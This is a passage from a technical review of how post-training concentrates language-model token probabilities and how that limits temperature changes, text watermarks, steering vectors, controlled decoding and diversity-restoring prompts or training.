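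A rare mistake can still ruin a long answer. Suppose every answer has 200 tokens and one badly chosen token makes it wrong. The losses in the table then correspond to one extra such token in about 530 for Llama-3.1-8B, 900 for its tuned version, 970 for Llama-3-70B and 5,900 for its tuned version. By this rough measure, the small tuned model is about as fragile as the large base model. A token with a probability of one in 900 adds less than 0.01 nats to the entropy of a step, so these differences would barely show in average entropy.

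Accuracy is also an indirect measure of influence. A new temperature could change the wording of every sentence without changing which option the model picks. The tuned 70B model might also lose little accuracy because it recovers better from an odd token, even if its distributions are no more peaked than the base model's.

A second test by Yang and colleagues has a similar problem. They sampled 200 answers per question at the tighter setting and measured how much the score varied between random draws. The standard deviation for single answers was 27.8 for Llama-3-70B and 16.4 for its tuned version. They call the branching factor a strong predictor of this spread, but the 8B and 70B DeepSeek models both have a branching factor of 1.23 and standard deviations of 27.1 and 14.3. Model size, or how often the model is right, seems to matter at least as much.

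### Answers that stay the same across temperatures

Raising the temperature also does little to make a tuned model give different answers. In Liu's TruthfulQA test, all ten sampled answers fell into one group of similar wording for 62% of the questions at temperature 0.3, 40% at 1 and 38% at 1.5.

So temperature has a clear effect at low values and almost none above 1. In the two-token example, a token with a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1 still has only about 1% at temperature 1.5, which may explain why. If an answer's content depends on a few steps where the alternative is this unlikely, ten samples will usually agree.

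These percentages depend heavily on the measure and the model. When Liu grouped answers by meaning instead of wording, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group rose from 40% to 79%. Homogeneous answers are also a serious problem in some tuned models and nearly absent in others. Grouped by wording, the share was 28.5% for the tuned Qwen3-14B, 5.5% for a tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and 1% for a tuned Mistral 7B. The base version of Qwen3-14B was also at 1%, so changing the temperature could do little to lower it.

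The homogeneity makes it harder to detect doubtful answers by checking whether samples disagree. When all ten samples agree, this method can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Liu found that token entropy still helped slightly on those questions. A wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### How a watermark leaves a trace

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) introduced the method that most later watermarks build on. Before generating each token, the software computes a number from the previous token and uses it to seed a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a bonus δ to the logit of every green token and samples as usual. Anyone who knows how the software makes the lists can rebuild them from the text and count the green tokens without running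 the model.

If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of $T$ tokens contains about $T/2$ green ones. The detector computes how far the actual count $G$ is above this, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

A threshold of $z > 4$ flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts by mistake. A stricter version bans red tokens, so 16 tokens are always enough to detect the watermark. But if "Obama" is red after "Barack", the model can't write the name. Giving green tokens a bonus instead avoids this, because a token with nearly all the probability remains the most likely even when it is red.

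The same property makes peaked text hard to mark. Suppose that δ is 2, one token has probability $p$, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many others. The likely token is green half the time. The table shows the average result:

| Probability of the top token | Expected share of green tokens | Tokens needed for an expected $z$ of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost zero (flat distribution) | 88% | 28 |
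| 0.5 | 83% | 36 |
| 0.9 | 64% | 215 |
| 0.99 | 52% | about 13,000 |

The peak hardly matters up to a probability of 0.5. Beyond 0.9, the required length grows rapidly because it depends on the inverse square of the excess over 50%. Real text mixes these cases, and its few uncertain steps supply most of the trace.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested these settings on 500 texts of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small base model. Each text had an average of 159.5 green tokens, and the detector identified 98.4% of the texts. Nearly all the texts it missed had low entropy, and many were passages that the model had memorised. When they left out the quarter of texts with the most peaked distributions, the detector identified all the rest.

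For a small bonus, one can write the size of the trace exactly. If the green list holds probability $P$ at some step, the bonus raises it by about $\delta P(1-P)$, the response described earlier for a single token. Averaging over random green lists gives an excess of

$$\frac{\delta}{4}\left(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\right)$$

The trace therefore depends on how often the model would write something different on a second try.

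Google's SynthID watermark works differently but has the same limit. Each of its layers runs a tournament between two tokens drawn from the model's distribution, in which a green token beats a red one. The winner is green three quarters of the time if the two tokens differ, but only half the time if they are the same, because the tournament then changes nothing. *More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected green share is therefore $\frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_i p_i^2$. It also uses the entropy to derive an upper bound of $\frac{1}{4}(1 - 1/B)$ on the excess over 50%, where $B$ is the branching factor. A fall in $B$ from 12 to 1.2 lowers this ceiling from 23 percentage points to about 4. At the ceiling, detecting the watermark equally reliably from a single layer would take about 30 times as much text.

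SynthID normally uses 30 layers, and each starts from the distribution produced by the previous one. Chen and colleagues prove that every layer lowers the expected entropy, which leaves less for the next layer to use. They then weakened each layer by mixing 80% of its output with 20% of its input. On 150-token texts from a tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the detection rate from 75.1% to 79.7%, at one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked texts.

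### Watermarks in base and tuned models

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison. Its watermark uses a secret sequence of random numbers to make the model's random choices. The text still follows the model's original distribution, so the watermark can be detected only through the text's correlation with the secret sequence. If a model always writes the same text, there is no such correlation, and Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that no watermark of this kind can work in that case.

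They measure the room for a watermark as 1 minus the average probability of the tokens that the model wrote. Because the model samples each token from its own probabilities, this equals, on average, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, the quantity that limits the other two methods. It was 0.59 for the base model LLaMA-7B and 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on example answers. The length of text needed to detect a watermark grows with the inverse square of this quantity, so Alpaca should need roughly four times as much text as LLaMA.

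Kuditipudi and colleagues found that detection became reliable once this quantity, multiplied by the number of tokens, exceeded about 60. At each model's average, that takes about 100 tokens for LLaMA and about 210 for Alpaca, just above the 200-token limit they set for Alpaca's answers. Adding a bonus of 2 nats to green tokens, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues do, worked noticeably better on Alpaca because it changes the distribution, but the text is then no longer guaranteed to be statistically unchanged.

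LLaMA continued news articles while Alpaca answered instructions, so the difference in task could explain much of the gap. Alpaca also had only SFT, so the result is not evidence about the effects of preference optimisation. Watermarking one model's base, SFT and DPO checkpoints on the same prompts would be a cleaner test, but such comparisons are scarce.

More recent tests cover only tuned models. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had models from four families rewrite passages of Dickens with a watermark. They call Google's open Gemma 3 models "not suitable" because the outputs have very low entropy, even at the smallest size, and almost no Gemma setting left a strong watermark trace.

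This shows that tuned models of similar size can differ a lot, but it doesn't show that tuning made Gemma peaked, because the study included no base models. Rewriting is also a narrow task, since the source text already determines most of the answer. Fernandez and colleagues plotted a setting only if at least 70% of its rewrites were close to the original length, so some Gemma settings could be missing for that reason instead.

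The same study contains a good test of whether temperature can restore the trace. The models rewrote short programs at three temperatures, and the detector had a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The table gives the share of programs that still passed their tests, followed by the share of those that the detector caught:

| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 1.2 | τ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92% / 3% | 89% / 11% | 71% / 29% |
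| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92% / 0% | 92% / 0% | 90% / 0% |

In the 8B model, a higher temperature makes the watermark detectable but breaks many of the programs. In the 70B model, it has almost no effect on either. This matches the MMLU results, where the large tuned model was also the least sensitive to sampling settings. Watermarking is more promising on ordinary prose. For English Wikipedia text, raising the 8B model's temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 cut the chance of a false alarm for a typical passage from about 1 in 70 to less than 1 in 100 million.

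Code is hard to watermark even without preference training. *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "import numpy as", after which "np" is almost certain and the entropy is only 0.048. In tests on StarCoder, a programming model without preference training, adding the watermark bonus at every step lowered the share of HumanEval problems solved from 33.4% to 25.3%, and the detector found 65% of the marked programs. With SWEET, an earlier method that skips low-entropy steps in both marking and detection, the model solved 30.1% and the detector found 79%. Marking the low-entropy steps had reduced quality, and including them in the detector's count had added mostly noise.

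The HeavyWater watermark, introduced in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025), gives tokens random scores that are occasionally very large, instead of labelling them green or red. The paper proves that this improves detection when entropy is low. Each uncertain step gives the detector more evidence, but a step with only one possible token still gives none.

### How a vector inside the network reaches the logits

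Hidden-state steering acts before the logits are computed. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called the residual stream, as input and adds its own output to it. Steering adds a vector $v$, multiplied by a strength α, to this stream at some layer. The vector shifts the logits directly because it stays in the stream until the output layer. It also shifts them indirectly by changing the input to the layers in between, which changes their outputs.

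If the software adds the vector just before the output layer, the vector acts on the logits only directly, by adding a fixed bonus to each one. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* shows that, for a small vector, the resulting KL divergence is half the variance of these bonuses, weighted by the model's own probabilities. This variance is tiny in a peaked distribution unless the vector is large, so late steering loses influence for the same reason a watermark does.

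In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector at its last layer. The vector mostly raised the probability of starting an answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three quarters of the same improvement, so most of the vector's benefit came from one early token choice.

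### The theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses a common way of choosing the vector. One takes the average hidden state for texts that express a concept, such as joy, and subtracts the average for texts that don't. The proofs use a simplified model without intermediate layers. In that model, the steered probability of token $x$ is proportional to

$$p(x)\,e^{\alpha M(x)}$$

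where $M(x)$ is the average log-probability of $x$ after texts with the concept minus its average after the other texts. This has the same form as reweighting by an outside scorer, with α in place of γ. Under greedy decoding, the target wins once α exceeds the log-odds gap divided by the difference in $M$.

Suppose that a neutral token A has probability 0.95 and $M = 0$, a loosely related token B has 0.04 and $M = 1$, and the target C has 0.01 and $M = 2$:

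| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 83.9% | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 13.9% | 69.7% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 6.6% | 90.5% |

As α increases, C follows an S-shaped curve, so steering has little effect at first, then a large effect, then little again. B rises and then falls. A token gains probability only while its $M$ is above the current average, and that average rises with α. The paper proves both patterns in general and shows that tokens outside the concept peak earlier than those within it.

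Experiments steering eleven models, with up to 8 billion parameters, towards twelve concepts mostly agreed with this. Another model judged whether each answer expressed the concept. The curves were usually S-shaped, with exceptions when punctuation became the most likely token. One early rise in "evil" was the judge's error, since it had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. The loss on ordinary text grew with the square of α near zero. It levelled off at very large α, because the network rescales its hidden state before the output layer and a huge steering vector leaves the prompt little influence.

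These patterns appeared in both base and tuned models, though the two may need different steering strengths. The value of α depends on the length of the vector and the scale of the hidden states, so an α of 50 in one model can't be compared directly with an α of 100 in another.

In theory, hidden-state steering could escape the problem if we compute a new steering vector from the tuned model. Suppose again that tuning raises every probability to the power $k$. The log-odds gap grows by a factor of $k$, but $M$ is computed from the model's own log-probabilities, so with a new vector it grows by the same factor and the required α stays the same. A fixed logit bonus doesn't grow in this way. If we reuse the base model's vector, the required α depends on how the network became sharper. If the output layer's weights grew, the old vector's effect grew with them, but if the hidden states grew instead,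 α has to rise by a factor of $k$. Real tuning doesn't match either case exactly, so this is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### The same vector in a base model and its tuned version

Experiments that would test it are rare. Sinii and colleagues come closest. They trained vectors for every layer on mathematics problems, with the model's own weights frozen, then moved the vectors between base and tuned versions of the same model. The table gives the improvement as a share of what the receiving model gained from vectors trained on itself:

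| Model | Base model's vectors in the tuned model | Tuned model's vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 28% |

The base model's vectors work fairly well in the tuned model (first column), which suggests that tuned models don't resist hidden-state steering in general. The tuned model's vectors lose most of their effect in the base model. One possible reason is that they depend on habits, such as working in steps, that the base model doesn't have.

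These figures are limited evidence about strength, though, because each is relative to the receiving model's own gain, so 94% of a small gain could be less than 38% of a large one. The vectors also kept their original size, and nobody varied α to find how much each model needed. A direct test would add the same vector to both versions at a range of strengths and record the log-odds gap before and after.

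The study also suggests that entropy is not a fixed obstacle to steering, because steering vectors can change it. With sampling at temperature 1, no single-layer vector matched the results of vectors at all layers, but several did under greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues conclude that a vector at one layer can't reduce entropy enough, which implies that training the full set of vectors partly sharpened the distribution.

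### What outsiders can still adjust

All of these experiments need control over decoding or access to the network's internals. Open models offer both, but some of the strongest closed models now block even basic sampling settings. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* documentation, Anthropic's 2026 model requires temperature to be 1 or left unset, and top-p to be 0.99 or left unset. It rejects top-k, which limits sampling to a fixed number of the most likely tokens. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists nearly identical limits.

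Other Anthropic models no longer support these settings. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, says that Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. This documentation covers only Anthropic's models, and other developers set their own limits.

Silently ignoring a setting is worse for research than rejecting it. Someone who ran Liu's temperature test on Claude Sonnet 5 would find equally varied answers at 0.3 and 1.5, and could easily conclude that its distributions are extremely peaked, when the temperature never changed. Outsiders can still measure how varied the answers are by sampling many at the default setting and counting how often they agree, but this can't show how much a given intervention would change them.

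## Where can an intervention still change the output, and at what cost?

An intervention has the most effect at the few steps where the model's probability is split between tokens that lead to different answers. Tuned models still have such steps, even when their average entropy is low. A stronger intervention at every step can also work, but it distorts steps that needed no change. Raising the temperature tends to boost nonsense tokens more than sensible alternatives. Prompting and changes to training can restore part of the lost variety, though not always at the steps where someone wants to steer.

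### Forking tokens

Two things determine how much a push on one token changes the final answer. Suppose that the token has probability $p$, and that the model reaches some outcome with probability $a$ after this token and $b$ after any other. The overall chance of the outcome is $pa + (1-p)b$. A small bonus δ on the token's logit changes this chance at the rate

$$p(1-p)(a-b)$$

If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 nats adds about 2 percentage points to the probability of the outcome when $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.08 points when $p$ is 0.01. If the choice is between two synonyms, $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, so the bonus has almost no effect on the outcome, however uncertain the step is.

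*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) defines a forking token as one that would lead to a very different outcome if it were swapped for another likely token. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one answer greedily, then tried each reasonably likely alternative at each position and sampled many continuations. On one factual question, the correct answer (Robin Tunney) was the most common outcome until token 34, after which nearly all continuations ended with a wrong one (Mia Sara). Some forks were at unremarkable places, such as a punctuation mark or the choice between "that" and "who".

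Noise can easily look like a fork when there are few samples per position, so *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 200 continuations per alternative on 100 multiple-choice questions, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distribution of final answers stayed the same or drifted slowly at most positions and changed sharply at a few. The analysis of steps that moved more than 15 percentage points of probability between answers covered 35 questions, and the one with a 20-point threshold covered 21, so many answers apparently had no single step that important. The method ignores alternatives with a probability below 5%, so where the distribution is peaked, it can miss forks that a strong enough intervention could still reach.

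Measuring entropy is a less direct way to look for forks, but it takes less computation. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth were above 0.672, close to the entropy of a fair coin flip (0.693). The high-entropy tokens were often words that set the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "since". The lowest-entropy ones mostly completed words, code or formulas.

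Wang and colleagues then gave the uncertain fifth of tokens and the rest separate temperatures. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy much more at the uncertain tokens than at the others. Raising it worked much better at the uncertain tokens than at the others, where it could produce nonsense. Part of this contrast arises because there are four times as many other tokens, which gives the model four times as many chances to make a mistake. The results still suggest that extra randomness belongs at steps where the model already has several plausible continuations.

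Reinforcement learning seems to leave the high-entropy positions in roughly the same places. When Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model on checkable rewards, about 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same for the base and final models on the same text. A base model's high-entropy positions may therefore be a good guide to where to intervene in its trained version. The test didn't cover SFT or preference optimisation, which could move these positions more.

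### Restarting an answer, and surprising the model

If a model commits to an answer early, late interventions might do more harm than good. Yang and colleagues tested this by cutting off the DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B model's answers at token 25 or token 200 and resampling the rest. Accuracy on MMLU fell in both cases, and they report a sharper fall at token 200. They conclude that the model has committed to a path by then, and that anyone who wants several different answers should branch early.

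But this procedure, as described, shouldn't lower accuracy. If the model samples both the first 200 tokens and the continuation from its own distribution, the complete text has the same distribution as an ordinary answer. Any single restart can turn out better or worse, but the average shouldn't change, whatever the branching factor. The drop must therefore come from something else, such as different sampling settings for the continuation or a non-random choice of answers to restart. A general penalty for late restarts would also be surprising given the *Forking Fast* results for the same model, where the mix of final answers hardly changed over long stretches of text.

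The advice to branch early may still be right. The first 200 tokens often settle the main choices in an answer, so continuations sampled after that point mostly repeat the same answer. Forcing in a token that the model would almost never write is different from resampling, and could well do more damage late in an answer.

New information in the context can also raise the branching factor. As an earlier section described, random tokens or a message about an unexpected problem had this effect, though least in the most heavily tuned models. An ordinary prompt can do the same. When Yang and colleagues asked models to write about a topic without certain words, banning more words sometimes raised the branching factor instead of lowering it. None of this makes the model more likely to write a particular target, but a smaller bonus may be enough if the new information narrows the log-odds gap.

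### Should the strength change from step to step?

With a fixed γ, the same multiplier applies at forks and at steps where grammar allows only one word. *ECO Decoding* adjusts it with two entropies, one for the language model and one for the scorer, which here is a classifier that estimates whether a reply has the desired emotion or purpose. The steered probability is proportional to

$$p(x)^{a_p}\,w(x)^{\lambda a_w}, \qquad a = 1 + \frac{1}{1+H}$$

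where $p$ is the model's probability, $w$ is the scorer's weight, λ is a fixed base strength, and $H$ is the entropy of whichever distribution the exponent belongs to. Both $a_p$ and $a_w$ are close to 1 when the entropy is high, and reach 2 when it is zero.

Greedy decoding depends only on the ratio of the two exponents, so the effective strength is

$$\gamma = \lambda\,\frac{a_w}{a_p}$$

This ranges from about half of λ, when only the model is confident, to about twice λ, when only the scorer is. ECO therefore withdraws control when the model is confident. One sentence in the paper describes the weights the other way round, but the formula and the rest of the explanation are clear. (The printed formula also applies softmax to probabilities instead of logits. With ten candidates and no extra smoothing, this would keep $a_p$ between 1.30 and 1.31 however confident the model was, so the code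 probably uses logits.)

Deng and colleagues did the opposite when they doubled γ for the more peaked Qwen models. In the earlier example of a peaked step, the gap is 5.2 nats and the scorer's signal is 3.0 nats. A fixed γ of 2 gives a push of 6.0 nats, which is enough to overcome the gap. If ECO starts from λ = 2, with an entropy of 0.25 nats for the model and 1 nat for the scorer, the exponents are 1.8 for the model and 1.5 for the scorer. This lowers γ to 1.67 and the push to 5.0 nats, which is too small to overcome the gap.

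Which rule is better depends on the goal. A reply can express happiness in many places, so the scorer can back off while the model finishes a fixed expression, then steer at the next adjective. A required phrase such as "The final answer is" has to appear in full, and backing off where the model is confident could break it. Deng and colleagues use confidence to set one strength for a whole model, whereas ECO uses it to vary the strength within each answer.

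The evidence for ECO is mixed. With the strength tuned so that grammar scores matched, it raised the share of replies with the right emotion from 79.9% to 82.8% on DialoGPT, a small dialogue model, when combined with a method called Director. On Llama 2 7B, the same comparison gave 75.4% and 75.7%, which is too close to count as an improvement. (On a second dataset, Llama 2 gained 2.7 points.)

The method seems to help because it pushes harder when the classifier is confident, while backing off when the language model is confident may not help. In a test that controlled emotion and purpose together, using only the language model's entropy lowered success from 80.5% to 79.2% on emotion and from 60.7% to 58.6% on purpose. Using the classifier's entropy raised success from the same baselines to 81.2% and 61.2%.

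DialoGPT is also much less peaked than the models in this debate. Its average entropy ranged from 3.0 before prepositions to 5.5 before interjections. *ECO Decoding* gives no unit, but even if these figures are in bits, the lower one equals 2.1 nats, over four times the highest average that Deng and colleagues could have measured for Llama. In a strongly tuned model, ECO would treat most steps as confident and could withdraw control at almost every step.

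### A signal that grows with the peak

Instead of entropy, one can measure how much an instruction changes the model's own predictions. Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, run the model twice at each step, once with an instruction such as "be helpful" ($P_2$) and once without it ($P_1$). They then exaggerate the difference:

$$\ln P = \ln P_2 + k\,a\,(\ln P_2 - \ln P_1)$$

Here $k$ is a fixed strength and $a$ varies by question. GPT-4.1 first scores an ordinary answer out of 100, and $a$ is 0 for a perfect score, 0.46 for a score of 50 and 0.96 for a score of 20. The method also lowers the temperature at steps where the instruction changes the distribution most.

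This kind of signal doesn't necessarily weaken in a peaked model. Suppose the top token leads the target by 6 nats without the instruction and by 2 nats with it. Each unit of $ka$ narrows the gap by 4 nats, so the target wins once $ka$ exceeds 0.5. If tuning doubled every logit difference, the gaps would be 12 and 4 nats and the signal would be 8 nats, so the required $ka$ would still be 0.5. An outside scorer with fixed weights would need twice the strength. Real tuning is less uniform, and if it has stopped an instruction from affecting the logits, there is no difference to amplify.

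On Llama-2-7B-Chat, answers with this steering beat ordinary ones on helpfulness by 57.9 percentage points (wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons). The variable temperature added 17.9 points over steering alone but lost 2.1 points on harmlessness. The 57.9-point figure overstates what steering contributes because the ordinary answers came from a model without the instruction, which could account for some of the gain, perhaps most of it. GPT-4.1 also set the steering strength and judged the results.

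### What too much strength costs

The cost of a large γ falls unevenly across steps. Suppose that a scorer gives a target token a signal of 3 nats over all the others, and that the model samples. The table shows the target's new probability, followed by the KL divergence of the steered distribution from the original in nats:

| Target's starting probability | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
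| 0.3 | 90% / 0.78 | 99.4% / 1.16 | 99.97% / 1.20 |
| 0.005 | 9% / 0.18 | 67% / 2.92 | 98% / 5.06 |

At the flatter step, γ = 1 already makes the target dominant, and γ = 2 removes nearly all the remaining variety for little benefit. At the peaked step, it takes γ = 2 to make the target likely, and the divergence is then sixteen times as large as at γ = 1. If the target had low probability for a good reason, the text goes wrong at this step.

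Measured losses range from slight to severe. *ECO Decoding* reports that as control strength rises, more replies have the desired attribute but grammar scores fall. In one test, heavy smoothing largely hid the differences in confidence that the method uses to determine when to weaken control. The share of replies with the right emotion rose from 82.8% to 85.7%, and the grammar score fell from 90.3 to 89.6. That drop is small, but a grammar score doesn't detect replies that are fluent but wrong.

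Accuracy can drop much more. In tests by Deng and colleagues, the earlier Ctrl-G system answered 60.6% of school math problems correctly, because it forced out the closing phrase before the model had finished reasoning. DECO-G reached 85.2% with the same Llama model and the same setting of γ = 1. Every DECO-G answer had the right format, so a format check alone would not reveal this kind of damage.

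### Flattening the distribution with temperature

If a peak blocks steering, an obvious remedy is to flatten it first by raising the temperature. The trouble is the long tail of unlikely tokens. Suppose that a model gives 99% to its top token, 0.9% to one sensible alternative, and 0.1% to 10,000 odd tokens combined:

| Temperature | Top token | Sensible alternative | Odd tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
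| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 3.5% | 17% |

The sensible alternative becomes about four times as likely and the odd tokens about 170 times as likely, so the model would write an odd token roughly every six tokens.

In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, Ahmed and Singh (2026) sampled stories at a temperature of 1.5. The stories were almost always gibberish and won 0% of comparisons against stories from min-p sampling, which drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. The gibberish also scored as the most varied text in the study, so a diversity measure can be badly misleading without a quality check.

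Truncation can remove the odd tokens, but it may remove the alternatives too. In the table's second row, the alternative has 4.4% of the top token's probability, so min-p with a threshold of 5% would cut it and leave only the top token. A threshold that is too low can also keep too many tokens. On a sample of GSM8K problems, Ahmed and Singh measured 79.3% accuracy with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1.5, min-p reached 75.6% with a threshold of 20% but only 61.0% with a threshold of 5%.

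The decoding method EPIC looks a few tokens ahead. It multiplies each candidate's probability by $e^{-\alpha H}$, where $H$ is the expected entropy of the text that would follow and α comes from a calibration set. A positive α favours candidates that lead to more predictable text, and a negative α favours those that lead to less predictable text. With a lookahead of four tokens, EPIC's stories won 58% of comparisons with min-p's, and they overlapped less with each other than stories from min-p or top-p did.

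EPIC also solved 85.4% of the GSM8K sample. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/82, which suggests that the sample had 82 problems and that EPIC solved five more than greedy decoding. The story results are more interesting here because they suggest that decoding can add variety without producing nonsense. But the variety was in wording. The experiment also compared decoding methods with each other, so it doesn't measure how much of the diversity lost in post-training was restored.

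### Can prompting restore what training removed?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* concludes that changes at inference time alone cannot solve the loss of diversity. Its main evidence is that making Olmo 3 Think models skip their reasoning hardly changed how varied their answers were. The largest recovery was on story writing, where the diversity score rose by 0.046, about an eighth of the 0.34 lost during training. On IFEval, the score rose by 0.025, compared with a loss of 0.153.

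Karouzos and colleagues also cite Verine and colleagues (2025) for the claim that raising the sampling temperature cannot recover diversity lost in training. The gibberish at a temperature of 1.5 fits this claim, but neither result rules out recovering diversity with prompts that ask for variety.

*Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that proposed typicality bias, tests such a prompt. The user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of one joke. A stock joke is the most likely reply to a request for one joke, but five copies of it would be a poor reply to a request for five. In creative writing, the prompt raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. After DPO, the 70B version of Tülu 3 had a diversity score of 10.8%, down from 45.4% for the base model. The prompt raised the score to about 30%, recovering more than half of the loss.

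These results can be reconciled. The weights still contain the other jokes, and a different prompt can bring them out, so "cannot be restored at inference" is too strong as a general claim. But the new prompt leaves the peak in place, and the original request would still produce the stock joke. The model could also be nearly certain of each next token while writing a varied list, in which case a watermark or an outside scorer would have no more room to influence the choice of token than before. Prompting is therefore more useful for getting several different answers than for changing one particular token.

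### Training that controls entropy

Developers can also stop the distribution from becoming so peaked in the first place. The KL penalty in preference optimisation consists of two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first part rewards entropy, and the second, the cross-entropy, penalises answers that the starting model considers unlikely. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, multiply the entropy by a separate weight α. The optimum of their method, called H-DPO, is

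$$\pi^*(y) \propto \left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The expression in brackets is the optimum of ordinary DPO, so at the optimum, H-DPO has the same effect as sampling whole answers from DPO at temperature α.

H-DPO can raise or lower a model's entropy through its parameter α, but the H-DPO paper mainly uses it to sharpen the model. After training from the SFT version of Zephyr, the entropy at a sampling temperature of 1 was 0.98 with α = 0.8, 1.32 with α = 1 (ordinary DPO) and 1.72 with α = 1.2. The paper recommends 0.9 or 0.95 for tasks that need accuracy, and a value above 1, such as 1.1, where diversity matters more. On GSM8K, the average score was 28.8 with α = 0.9 and 26.4 with ordinary DPO, but both averages varied by about two points between training runs, so the difference could be chance.

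The sharpened models can also produce more varied text. They lost less accuracy as the sampling temperature rose, so users could raise it further. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models with a smaller α had higher entropy than the DPO model at the same accuracy. H-DPO can therefore reasonably be called good for diversity if the user is free to choose the temperature, but its usual settings do not make the distribution flatter.

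Karouzos and colleagues list other training remedies, including a method by Slocum and colleagues (2025) that also weights the two parts of the penalty separately, and one by Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) that takes diversity into account in preference optimisation. They suspect that such changes to the algorithm are necessary, because the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 had different training data but ended up with similarly low diversity. More varied data delayed the loss of diversity but didn't prevent it. Research on steering still lacks an experiment that compares the γ needed to reach the same target in models trained with and without entropy control.

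### What a peak is good for

A tuned model is useful largely because of the same concentration of probability that makes it hard to steer. On GSM8K, post-training mostly made Olmo 3 more reliable at solving problems the base model could already solve. All the Olmo 3 models, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. On a single attempt, the base model was right 56% of the time and the finished Think model 93%.

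Sampling several answers can recover some of that reliability for the base model, but requires more computation. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its GSM8K accuracy by 24 points, to about 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off on science questions. Even with a vote among eight answers, the base model's score varied slightly more (standard deviation 13.2) than the tuned Llama-3-70B's did with a vote among three (11.4).

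A peaked distribution also makes bad tokens less likely to be sampled. Earlier comparisons of base and tuned models couldn't separate this effect from the other effects of tuning. The H-DPO experiment isolates it better because the models differed only in α, and those with lower entropy degraded less at high temperatures. Flattening a model's distributions to make it easier to steer is therefore likely to remove some of this protection at every step, including the many where no one wants to intervene.

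The benefit disappears when the peak is on a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, voting among 16 answers was less accurate than using a single greedy answer for every Olmo 3 model, because the most common answer was often a popular misconception. On HumanEval, Think solved more programming problems than Instruct on the first attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but fewer within 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%). Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think's extra attempts being too similar to its first.
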